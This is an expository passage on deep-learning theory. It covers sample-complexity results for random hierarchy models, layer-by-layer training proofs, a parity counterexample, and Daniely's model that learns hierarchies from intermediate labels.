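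Earlier experiments suggested that a deep network needs about $m^L$ examples and a shallow one about $m^{s^L}$. For $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=5$ levels, that is about a thousand examples for the deep network and $10^{19}$ for the shallow one. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves the positive half of this conjecture, that deep networks can learn from so few examples. It shows that, under mild conditions on the rules, a convolutional network with $L$ layers learns from $m^{(1+o(1))L}$ examples in polynomially many gradient steps if its layers are trained one after another.

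The proof relies on synonyms, groups of $s$ symbols that the same parent symbol can produce. Synonyms carry the same information about the label, so the first trained layer can learn to represent them alike from the labels alone. The next layer then receives a shorter input with one level fewer, and the process repeats. This works only if the label is correlated with the low-level parts, each layer receives a clean signal, and the features each layer learns are useful to the next.

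A hierarchy without the first of these conditions may not help. For example, the parity of eight bits is the exclusive-or of two parities of four bits, each of which is the exclusive-or of two parities of two bits. This hierarchy is regular, but on uniform inputs no part of it except the whole is correlated with the label. Ren and colleagues also use knowledge of $s$ to design their network so that its layers match the levels of the data.

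Daniely's hierarchical model doesn't need such correlations, because the learner receives the intermediate labels directly. The argument for the model's realism is that people supply such labels all the time. Someone who can recognise a car can also point out its wheels and windows, which reveals parts of the procedure the brain uses. Daniely suggests that the internet contains an enormous number of such labels, from very simple to very complex, and that large language models succeed largely because of them.

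Daniely's theorem about majority votes over random gates is the formal version of this idea, with the circuit in place of the brain. For a circuit with 1,000 gates in each layer, votes over three gates and all $2^{1{,}000}$ possible inputs, the theorem requires more than about six million labels per layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also requires many training examples. If each label is a threshold of a quadratic polynomial in simpler labels, the bound on examples grows like the fifth power of the number of labels, which is $10^{15}$ for 1,000 labels. Daniely expects these bounds to be far from optimal.

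In practice, an image usually comes with one label rather than all the labels that apply to it. Efficient algorithms can learn the hierarchical models from single labels, but it is not known whether gradient descent on a neural network can. The training method analysed in the proof trains one layer at a time and uses an unusual loss function. Most importantly, nobody has yet tested the central hypothesis that real data has a suitable hierarchy once there are enough labels. Daniely proposes looking for such hierarchies in real data, which could also help interpret what a trained network has learned.
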